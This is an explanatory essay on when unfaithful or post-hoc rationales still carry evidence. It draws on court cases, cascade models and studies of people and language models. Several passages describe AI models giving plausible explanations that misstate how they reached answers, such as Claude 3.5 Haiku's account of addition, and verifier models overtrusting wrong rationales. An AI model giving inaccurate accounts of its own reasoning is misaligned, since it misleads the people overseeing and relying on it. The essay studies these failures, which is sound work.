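People distinguished correct answers from wrong ones best when they read no arguments. Arguments for wrong answers made those answers seem more plausible, and arguments against correct answers lowered those answers' ratings by more than a point. Even when people read both sides, the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers was about a third smaller than when they read neither.

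Arguments for correct answers also lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers may take an argument that an obvious answer is "plausible" to mean that it is only plausible.

Seventeen language models rated the same answers, and arguments for wrong answers shifted their ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they shifted people's. Unlike people, the models also raised their ratings of correct answers after reading an argument in favour. Using a second model to judge the first one's explanations would therefore not have solved the problem.

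The study doesn't prove that the arguments were worthless to an ideal reader. It didn't measure whether the arguments for correct answers were better than those for wrong ones, and a careful reader might have noticed that the case against the bedroom was weak. The comparison ratings also came from different people. But the raters already knew about bedrooms and radios, so they had little to learn from the arguments, which changed their minds anyway. Palta and colleagues note that facts may restrict what a writer can argue more on scientific or legal questions than they do here.

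A convincing argument is weak evidence if its writer could have defended a wrong answer almost as well. A judge's opinion is weak evidence for the same reason when the judge needs only one favourable point out of ten.

### Reasons that nobody can check

Skill matters less if readers can check what the writer says. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that when an AI system advises someone on a single decision, its explanation helps to the extent that the person can use it to verify the answer, and that its faithfulness matters much less.

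One of their examples is a maze. The system claims that there is a way through and highlights a path. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can quickly check whether the highlighted one goes through a wall. This check works whether the system found its answer by searching for that path or by some other method.

The explanation has to fit the question. If the system highlights a path that hits a wall, there may still be another way through. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them doesn't help much, because the reader would still have to find paths to the other two. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest paths to all three would help.

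An example of an unfaithful explanation that people can verify comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. In his account, people often solve a problem by intuition and justify the answer afterwards, as some do with the bat-and-ball problem. By contrast, a complete list of a large model's numerical weights is faithful but too long to check.

A system that is usually wrong can still help people who can check its explanations. In another of their examples, Avery identifies images correctly 80% of the time, Blake 50% and the AI 10%. If both people can tell from the explanation whether the AI is right, they can accept its correct answers and identify the other images themselves. Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Without a way to check, they would do better to ignore the AI.

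Fok and Weld also compared 29 tasks from earlier experiments to see when a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and the team did better than both of its members in all five. In the other 24 tasks, the team clearly failed to do so in 21, and in the remaining three it succeeded with or without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after other researchers had published the results, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

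Explanations that people can't check may be worse than useless because they can still increase trust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found in an experiment that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. Citations, which give people something to look up, were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged an AI's answers to questions about a document. Those who also saw a language model's explanation relied on the AI more than those who had only the document, and they missed errors as a result. More text from the same model may not fix this, since *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) finds that making errors easier to spot requires outside information suited to the subject.

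A faithful explanation that nobody can check could have the same effect. Unfaithfulness adds a further danger, because a writer whose reasons don't have to match the decision can choose whatever sounds best. The loan officer who invents documents is the extreme case. But a reader who never sees a file can still learn from the memos if the officer expects an auditor to open a few of the files and would lose the job over a fake payslip.

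Fok and Weld limit their argument to a single decision. They accept that faithful explanations may, over time, help people better understand what an AI system can do, and may help developers find its faults. That is a large concession, since a doctor who uses a system every day has good reason to care about its future answers too. Checkable explanations would show the doctor how often the system is right, but if they were unfaithful, they could hide when it is likely to fail.

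### When the question is about the cause

An applicant who suspects that an employer rejected her because of her race gains little from confirming that every fact in the employer's memo is true, because she wants to know whether those facts were the reason. US law on government agencies distinguishes the actual reason for a decision from whether the decision can be justified, although courts don't always investigate the actual reason.

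The main rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Com. vs. Chenery Corp. et al* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was supervising the reorganisation of a company that owned water utilities. The company's managers bought shares that they expected to exchange for more than 10% of the new company's shares. The Commission refused to allow the exchange because it thought the courts had already ruled that managers in this position must not trade in their company's shares.

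The Court found that they had not. The managers had not committed fraud, and no existing rule prohibited the purchases. The Commission might have had other good grounds for its order, but the Court refused to supply them. It held that an agency must clearly disclose the grounds for its order, and that courts must judge the order on those grounds alone.

An agency can still try again. The Commission reconsidered the case, gave new reasons that drew on the governing statute and its own experience of reorganisations, and reached the same result. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld it. The Chenery rule ensures that the agency itself adopts the reasons, so a court or the agency's lawyers can't save the decision by supplying better ones. It doesn't guarantee that the reasons are faithful, though. A cynic could call the Commission's new reasons post-hoc, since it already knew what result it had favoured.

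Courts are less strict about other decisions. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress did not state, and that an appeals court may uphold a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it. In those cases, the court asks whether the result can stand. With an agency, it also asks whether the body that Congress put in charge made its choice on grounds that hold up.

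The Court went further in *Department of Commerce v. New York*. In 2018, Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said he was responding to a Justice Department request for better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects voters from racial discrimination.

The Supreme Court (2019) first held that the evidence supported the Secretary's decision. The Census Bureau had recommended using government records alone, which would have meant estimating the citizenship of about 35 million people. If the census asked about citizenship, the Bureau would have to estimate it for only 13.8 million, although it expected some people to answer wrongly. The Bureau also predicted that the question would reduce the response rate of households with noncitizens by 5.1%, but it couldn't rule out other causes for the pattern behind this figure. The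 Court concluded that the choice was reasonable and was the Secretary's to make.

The Court then held that the reason the Secretary gave "seems to have been contrived". He had begun work on the question about a week into the job, and the records contained no hint that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act at the time. His policy director didn't know why he wanted the question but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after the Secretary had contacted the Attorney General directly. They later turned down the Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

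The Court accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons, including political ones, as well as the stated reason. But it would not accept a sole stated reason that did not explain the decision. It sent the case back to the agency without holding that a citizenship question was itself unlawful.

The ruling shows that an explanation can succeed on one question and fail on another. Five justices found the Secretary's analysis of the data good enough to support his decision, and five found that his stated reason did not account for the decision. Only Chief Justice John Roberts was in both majorities, according to the list of justices in Willamette Law Online's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

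The justices could not have learned from the memo alone that its stated reason was contrived. They relied on more than 12,000 pages of internal documents and other evidence gathered during the lawsuit. Even with this evidence, the trial court could conclude only that the Secretary had acted for unknown reasons unrelated to the Voting Rights Act. Most people who read an official explanation have no such evidence to compare it with.

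Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that the evidence supported the decision and thought the Court should have stopped there. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He feared that opponents of any policy would now accuse officials of hiding their motives and demand their internal documents. That is a serious risk, and one reason courts rarely look into motives. But his approach would have left the public with no answer about why the question was there. The majority thought agencies owe the public genuine reasons and wrote that accepting contrived ones "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise".

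The government soon abandoned the question, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought probably made the remaining lawsuits moot.

### Mistaking an excuse for the evidence

A reader who understands how a rationale came about can always ignore it, so the rationale can't leave that reader worse off on average. It can if the reader misunderstands how it came about.

The loan officer approves everyone to earn the commission and cites one favourable document on a short form. A lender gains 1 from a good loan and loses 3 on a bad one, so it should lend only if the chance of a good loan is above 0.75. Without the form, the chance is 0.5 and the lender refuses. If the lender reads the form and knows about the commission, a citation raises the chance only to 0.566, so the lender still refuses and loses nothing.

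Now suppose the form convinces the lender that the officer based the decision on the documents and approves only applicants with at least three favourable documents out of four. The lender then puts the chance at 0.886 and lends whenever the form cites a document. It loses an average of 0.64 across all applicants. Everything on the form may be true, but the lender loses money because it draws a false conclusion about how the officer decides. It would have been better off if the officer had written nothing.

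An unfaithful explanation can lead readers to believe that changing the stated reason would have changed the decision. This is the most dangerous mistake it can cause, because the explanation itself encourages it. Someone who writes "I approved this loan because of the landlord's reference" invites the reader to believe that a bad reference would have led to a refusal.

Readers are also poor at reconstructing how a model's reasoning works, even with the whole text. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked people which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. The researchers counted a sentence as an influence if removing it changed the later sentence. People's answers did not match the results of these removals.

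Learning the truth about an explanation may not fully undo its effect. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what percentage of analysts had a positive view of each of four imaginary companies. Every percentage was equally likely at the outset, so the best first guess was 50. Participants then saw one analyst's recommendation, either on its own or with a short story, such as one about how capable the company's leaders were. They knew there was a 50% chance that the recommendation and any story were about a different company.

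When participants learned this, they should have gone back to 50. Those who had seen only the recommendation ended up an average of 1.3 points away from 50, in the direction of the recommendation. Those who had also seen a story ended up 4.2 points away.

The difference remained when Musolff and colleagues told people beforehand that the information was irrelevant. In that version, the recommendation moved beliefs by 0.5 points and the story by 3.5. Stories that gave neutral details about a company, such as where its offices were, had no clear extra effect. People were also slightly more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation, although the estimates were further from the correct answer.

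Musolff and colleagues asked some participants whether they had used the irrelevant story. The answers of those who denied it had still shifted by about one point on average. Most of the effect came from people who admitted using the story, so being aware of its influence wasn't enough to remove it.

These stories were "false" only because they were about another company, and participants should have ignored them completely. But an unfaithful explanation isn't always worthless. A reader who learns that a manager hired a friend out of friendship may be right to keep believing that the friend has run a large team. The experiment is more relevant to a reader who learns that a loan officer invented the documents. The effects were also small, at a few points out of 100, although the stories were short and participants had no stake in the companies beyond a possible bonus. The results suggest that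 a warning such as "these may not be the real reasons" would not fully protect someone who reads the explanation.

### The case for insisting on faithfulness

Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that unfaithful reasoning is most dangerous where mistakes do the most harm. They estimate that, among recent papers using chain of thought, 38% of those on medicine and 63% of those on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars treat it as a way to see how a model works.

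In one example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a stationary sign. The car then outputs a written explanation that there are no obstacles ahead. However sensible this sounds, engineers who believe it will look for a failure to detect the cyclist instead of the classification error they need to fix.

Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly than usual. They require the stated reasoning to be sound and to describe accurately how the model reached its answer, so a truthful report of a foolish decision would not count as faithful. The cyclist example depends only on the accuracy requirement.

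Barez and colleagues also present the opposing view that a chain of thought can be a useful proxy. For example, a model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use the explanation to check the diagnosis. They reply that such explanations may lead to too much trust and hide biases that would show up only in the model's actual process.

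Which side is right seems to depend on whether the doctor can confirm the textbook signs by examining the patient. If so, the doctor doesn't need to know how the model found the diagnosis. If not, the doctor has to judge whether the model is reliable for this kind of patient, and it would help a great deal to know that the model was matching the patient to past cases, because it might fail on someone unusual.

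A faithful explanation can help a reader who has no way of verifying the answer. Fok and Weld mention a system that detects lung cancer in scans and highlights a mark outside the lung as its reason. A doctor would have good reason to distrust a diagnosis based on that mark, but a plausible, unfaithful explanation would have hidden the system's reliance on it. They think such obviously bad reasons are rare, because systems often make mistakes for believable reasons. Even after spotting one, the doctor would still have to make the diagnosis from scratch.

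Whether a reader needs a faithful explanation depends on what they want to use it for. Barez and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One process in the model estimates the rough size of the answer from remembered patterns while others calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Anyone who follows those steps will get 95 and can see that the answer is right. But the explanation will mislead someone who wants to know how the model adds, and it may mislead someone trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

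The same distinction applies when a model explains someone else's decision. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, considers models that predict people's choices and give psychological reasons for them. Wang distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining why the person made it. A model that does the first two hasn't necessarily done the third, because it could predict the choice from patterns in past behaviour and then write a convincing rationale for it.

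Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone will turn down a gamble, and explains that the person fears losses more than they value gains. A storyteller who was told the choice could have written the same explanation. To show that the model has found the cause, researchers would need a test that the storyteller would fail. For example, they could describe the same outcomes as gains instead of losses and see whether people's choices change as expected if they fear losses. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as a general dislike of risk. Swapping the genders in the traffic dilemmas similarly tested models' explanations of their own choices.

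Wang doesn't object to using untested rationales to communicate an idea or suggest a hypothesis. The stricter standard applies to anyone who claims to know why a decision was made. A psychologist may still get a good idea for an experiment from the model's story about the gamble, even if the person turned the gamble down because they were in a hurry.

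## What does a rationale add when agents decide one after another?

Doctors who give a third opinion often know what the first two doctors recommended. A third doctor may go along with them and then cite a test of their own as the reason. If the doctor would have recommended the same treatment whatever the test showed, the rationale is unfaithful. A reader may still learn more from it than from the recommendation, because the rationale includes information from a new test, while the recommendation only repeats what the first two doctors said.

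Suppose doctors see a patient one after another, and each recommends treatment A or treatment B. One of the treatments is right, and at the outset both are equally likely to be the right one. Each doctor runs a separate test, which favours the right treatment 70% of the time. Each doctor knows what the earlier doctors recommended but not what their tests showed.

The first doctor recommends whichever treatment the test favours, say A. If the second test also favours A, the second doctor recommends A too. If it favours B, the two results cancel out, and we assume the second doctor follows the second test. Two recommendations of A therefore show that both tests favoured A. This happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if A is right and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if B is right, so the chance that A is right is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845.

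If the third test favours A as well, the third doctor's estimate rises to 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.927. If it favours B, it cancels one of the earlier results, and the estimate falls to 0.70. A is the better bet in both cases, so the third doctor recommends it. An onlooker who understands this learns nothing from the third recommendation and stays at 0.845. The fourth doctor is then in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that, so a hundred recommendations of A would be no stronger evidence than two.

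Economists call this an informational cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines it as a situation in which people do best to follow the choices they have seen others make, regardless of their own information. In one example, a referee learns that two other journals have rejected a paper and becomes more likely to reject it too.

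A cascade can be wrong even when everyone in it reasons correctly. The doctors settle on the wrong treatment 15.5% of the time, however many of them there are. (In the 1992 model, people toss a coin when their information is evenly balanced, which raises the figure to about 25%.) They would do much better if they could see each other's test results, since the majority of 21 tests is right 97% of the time.

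Language models may be especially prone to following each other. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had hundreds of copies of each of 13 models take turns recommending songs from a list of 48 that were new to them. Some copies could see how many recommendations each song already had, but no reasons. On average, seeing these counts shifted the models' recommendations away from their independent choices about nine times as far as it shifted people's choices in a well-known experiment. The comparison is rough, because the people downloaded real songs and the models read lyrics. Models trained to reason were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were listed by popularity.

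### A reason for a choice the crowd has settled

Suppose the third doctor also has to write a rationale for recommending A. How much a reader can learn from it depends on when the doctor would cite the test.

Suppose first that the doctor cites the result if it favours A, and otherwise writes only "I agree with my colleagues". As with the loan officer's memos, a reader who knows this habit can work out the result even when the writer leaves it out. A citation shows that the third test favoured A, which raises the chance to 0.927. If there is no citation, the test favoured B, and the chance falls to 0.70.

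A doctor who always claims a favourable result, inventing one if necessary, writes the same rationale in every case, so a reader who knows this keeps their probability at 0.845, while one who believes the claim raises it to 0.927.

The third doctor can mislead that reader without inventing a test, by presenting the first doctor's result in the notes as their own. The first doctor's test did favour A, but the trusting reader counts it twice and again arrives at 0.927. If the third doctor's own test favoured B, the three real results together support only 0.70.

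The table shows how likely each reader thinks it is that A is right.

| What the third doctor writes | Third test favoured A | Third test favoured B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the recommendation | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| The result if it favours A, otherwise no result | 0.927 | 0.70 |
| A result for A every time, invented or borrowed, to a reader who knows this | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| A result for A every time, invented or borrowed, to a reader who trusts it | 0.927 | 0.927 |

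The mistake grows as more doctors repeat an earlier result as their own. If ten in a row do so, a trusting reader counts twelve results for A and puts the odds at about 26,000 to 1, while the two real results support odds of a little over 5 to 1.

By the general test for information, the selective rationale in the second row provides only about 0.06 bits, but it can still matter a great deal to later doctors. If the third doctor cites no result, the fourth starts from a chance of 0.70 instead of 0.845. A fourth test that favours B then lowers the chance to 0.5, so the fourth doctor can reasonably recommend B, and the cascade has ended because recommendations depend on tests again.

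*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes cascades as fragile because even a long one rests on very little evidence. Publishing a single extra result can therefore be enough to break one. An unfaithful rationale can provide that result, as long as what the writer tends to say still depends on what the test showed.

### Telling a repeated reason from a new one

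Readers often can't tell from the text whether a reason is new. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this with two reports that both favour A, each right 70% of the time. The chance that A is right is 0.70 if the second report is a copy of the first, and 0.845 if it is independent. The reports look identical in both cases, so no estimate based on them alone can be right in both. Even an estimate halfway between the two is off by about 0.07 in either case.

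Some language models treat copies of a report as confirmation of it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models with news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people. Two small models accepted far more of the claims after three identical reports from different outlets than after one report. Llama 3.2 went from 6% to 71%, and phi4 from 21% to 90%. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims.

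Telling these two models that the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference. The same warning worked much better on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, which accepted 76% of the claims after three identical reports but none after being told that they had a single source. The warning was less effective when the three reports used different words. Gemini accepted every claim without it, and still accepted 36% after a note that the reports were rewrites of one story. An agent who rewords a predecessor's reason may therefore mislead readers more than one who copies it.

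It would also be a mistake to ignore every reason that shares a source with an earlier one. If two doctors read the same X-ray, the second may notice something the first overlooked, although neither can see what a blurry image doesn't show. Bara gives a formula for how many independent reports a group of overlapping ones is worth. For m reports whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other, and follow a bell curve, it is

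effective number = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 10 / 5.5 = 1.8 independent ones, and adding more reports cannot bring the total above 2.

Bara tested the idea by having a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue. Combining 32 estimates from a single memo as if they were independent gave ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time but did so only 26% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the ranges contained it 93% of the time. The model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its errors. Together, Bara's estimates imply that the 32 readings were worth only about 1.2 independent ones.

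Newer models can follow an instruction to count each source only once, but the instruction doesn't always help. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth one report when they were exact copies, three when their errors were independent, and 1.3 or 1.7 in between, depending on how much they overlapped.

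Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases with independent errors. This moved their answers further from the correct probability, because they discarded good evidence. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were copies. A reader of several rationales therefore needs to know whether their sources overlap and by how much.

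### When the next agent already has the evidence

The third doctor had a test result that nobody else had seen. But in many systems built from language models, every agent sees the same documents, so a rationale can't convey evidence that only one agent has.

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, studied a system in which one model answers a question from a set of documents and writes a rationale. A second model, the verifier, reads the question, documents, answer and rationale, then gives a final answer and judges whether the output is supported. They used 400 questions that require combining several facts, with DeepSeek as both models. They changed only the rationale, keeping the documents and the proposed answer the same.

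The original rationale hardly affected the accuracy of the final answers. Compared with no rationale, accuracy rose by half a percentage point on one set of questions and fell by one point on each of the other two. The verifier already had the documents, so the rationale could at best have helped it use them better, and it evidently used them about as well without the rationale.

Errors in the rationale had a much larger effect. Zhang and Wu either replaced a key detail, such as a name or date, with a wrong one or changed the rationale to point to a different answer. They also tried harmless rewording. The table shows how often each change altered the verifier's judgment of whether the output was supported.

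| Change to the rationale | Verifier asked only about support | Verifier also told to check the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 0% to 2.5% | 1% to 4% |
| Factual error | 10% to 22% | 34% to 55% |

Many of the changed judgments were reasonable, since an answer can be right while the rationale for it is wrong. On 100 of the questions, Zhang and Wu had the verifier judge the answer and the rationale separately. With a corrupted rationale, it still found the answer supported 84% to 90% of the time, but it found the rationale true to the documents only 11% or 12% of the time. When it gave a single verdict on both together, that verdict depended mostly on the rationale.

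Zhang and Wu also checked 42 corrupted rationales by hand. In 13 cases, the verifier had rejected a correct answer because the rationale was wrong. In 16, it had made the mistake they call overtrust, where it kept accepting the output despite the error. In a separate check, a person who didn't know the verifier's verdicts examined ten corrupted outputs that it had accepted, and judged nine unsupported or unclear. Both samples are small, and Zhang and Wu picked the ten outputs to examine overtrust, so the results don't show how often verifiers make this mistake in general.

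Zhang and Wu call a rationale "faithful" if it is true to the documents, whether or not it describes what caused the answer. The manager's memo about a friend would qualify, because every fact in it was in her file. Zhang and Wu also label all the original rationales "faithful", although 11 of the 100 they checked contained statements that were not true to the documents.

A verifier that reasons for longer may rely little on the rationale. When Zhang and Wu used DeepSeek-R1 as the verifier, factual errors in the rationale changed only 2% to 8% of its judgments. They suggest that it checked the answer against the documents itself. Such a verifier is hard to mislead, but there is little point in giving it the rationale.

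Reasons also added little in a study of agents that were all copies of one model. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The majority was right 77.35% of the time when the copies reconsidered alone, and exactly as often when they read each other's reasoning, which took 57% more text. Reading the reasoning changed 107 of the group's answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong.

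A bad reason can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hao and colleagues picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from another agent. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when no reason was given, and 87% of the time when the answer came with a specific but mistaken reason. With the same materials, adding the reason raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. The messages with reasons were longer, which may account for part of the effect. GPT-4o was also more likely to adopt the answer when the message contained only text that resembled reasoning, but DeepSeek was not.

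### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models don't provide independent evidence either, because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

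Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but using models from different companies did not solve the problem. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Kim and colleagues studied models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may differ for newer models.

A second opinion is less informative when two models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model answers 70% of questions correctly, and every question has three wrong options. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both choose the same wrong answer 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 3% of the time. When they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.49 / 0.52 = 0.94. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, that probability falls to 0.90. If they also fail on exactly the same questions,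 it falls to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.18) = 0.80, not far above the 0.70 for one model alone.

Models that make similar mistakes are also worse at checking each other. Kim and colleagues found that when they used one model's answers to grade other models, less accurate models scored higher than they deserved, because any mistake they shared with the grading model counted as correct. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that, of two equally common errors, models more readily adopt the one they already find plausible.

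These studies compare answers, but shared habits of justification would similarly reduce the value of a second rationale. Suppose two models each have a private file on a loan applicant, and both have learned to justify approvals by citing a steady income. If the second model approves the loan, it will cite a steady income whether or not its file mentions one, so its rationale adds nothing to the first model's.

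A partial habit has a weaker effect. Suppose the third doctor writes a favourable rationale out of habit 80% of the time and otherwise reports the third test honestly. A favourable rationale then has probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 if A is right and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if B is right. It raises the chance that A is right from 0.845 to only 0.856. A favourable rationale from a doctor who always reports the test would raise it to 0.927.

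It is less clear how similar different models' justifications are. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes research in which different models gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests, and in which their answers to creativity tests were more alike than people's. But *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the justifications that models gave for scoring the same texts and found only moderate overlap, even when the scores were similar. On average, the justifications shared 15% to 31% of their words, depending on what the models were scoring.

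*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) found that giving one model's chain of thought to other models often made their answers more consistent. If later models agree because they all read the same reasoning, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered separately.

Different wording does not prove that two models had different evidence. Two doctors can describe the same X-ray in quite different words, or write the same sentence after running separate tests. Bara tested a program that groups similar rationales together to count the separate sources behind them. Changing the style of the rationales changed the program's count by an average of 1.4, while a fourfold change in the real number of sources changed it by only 0.04.
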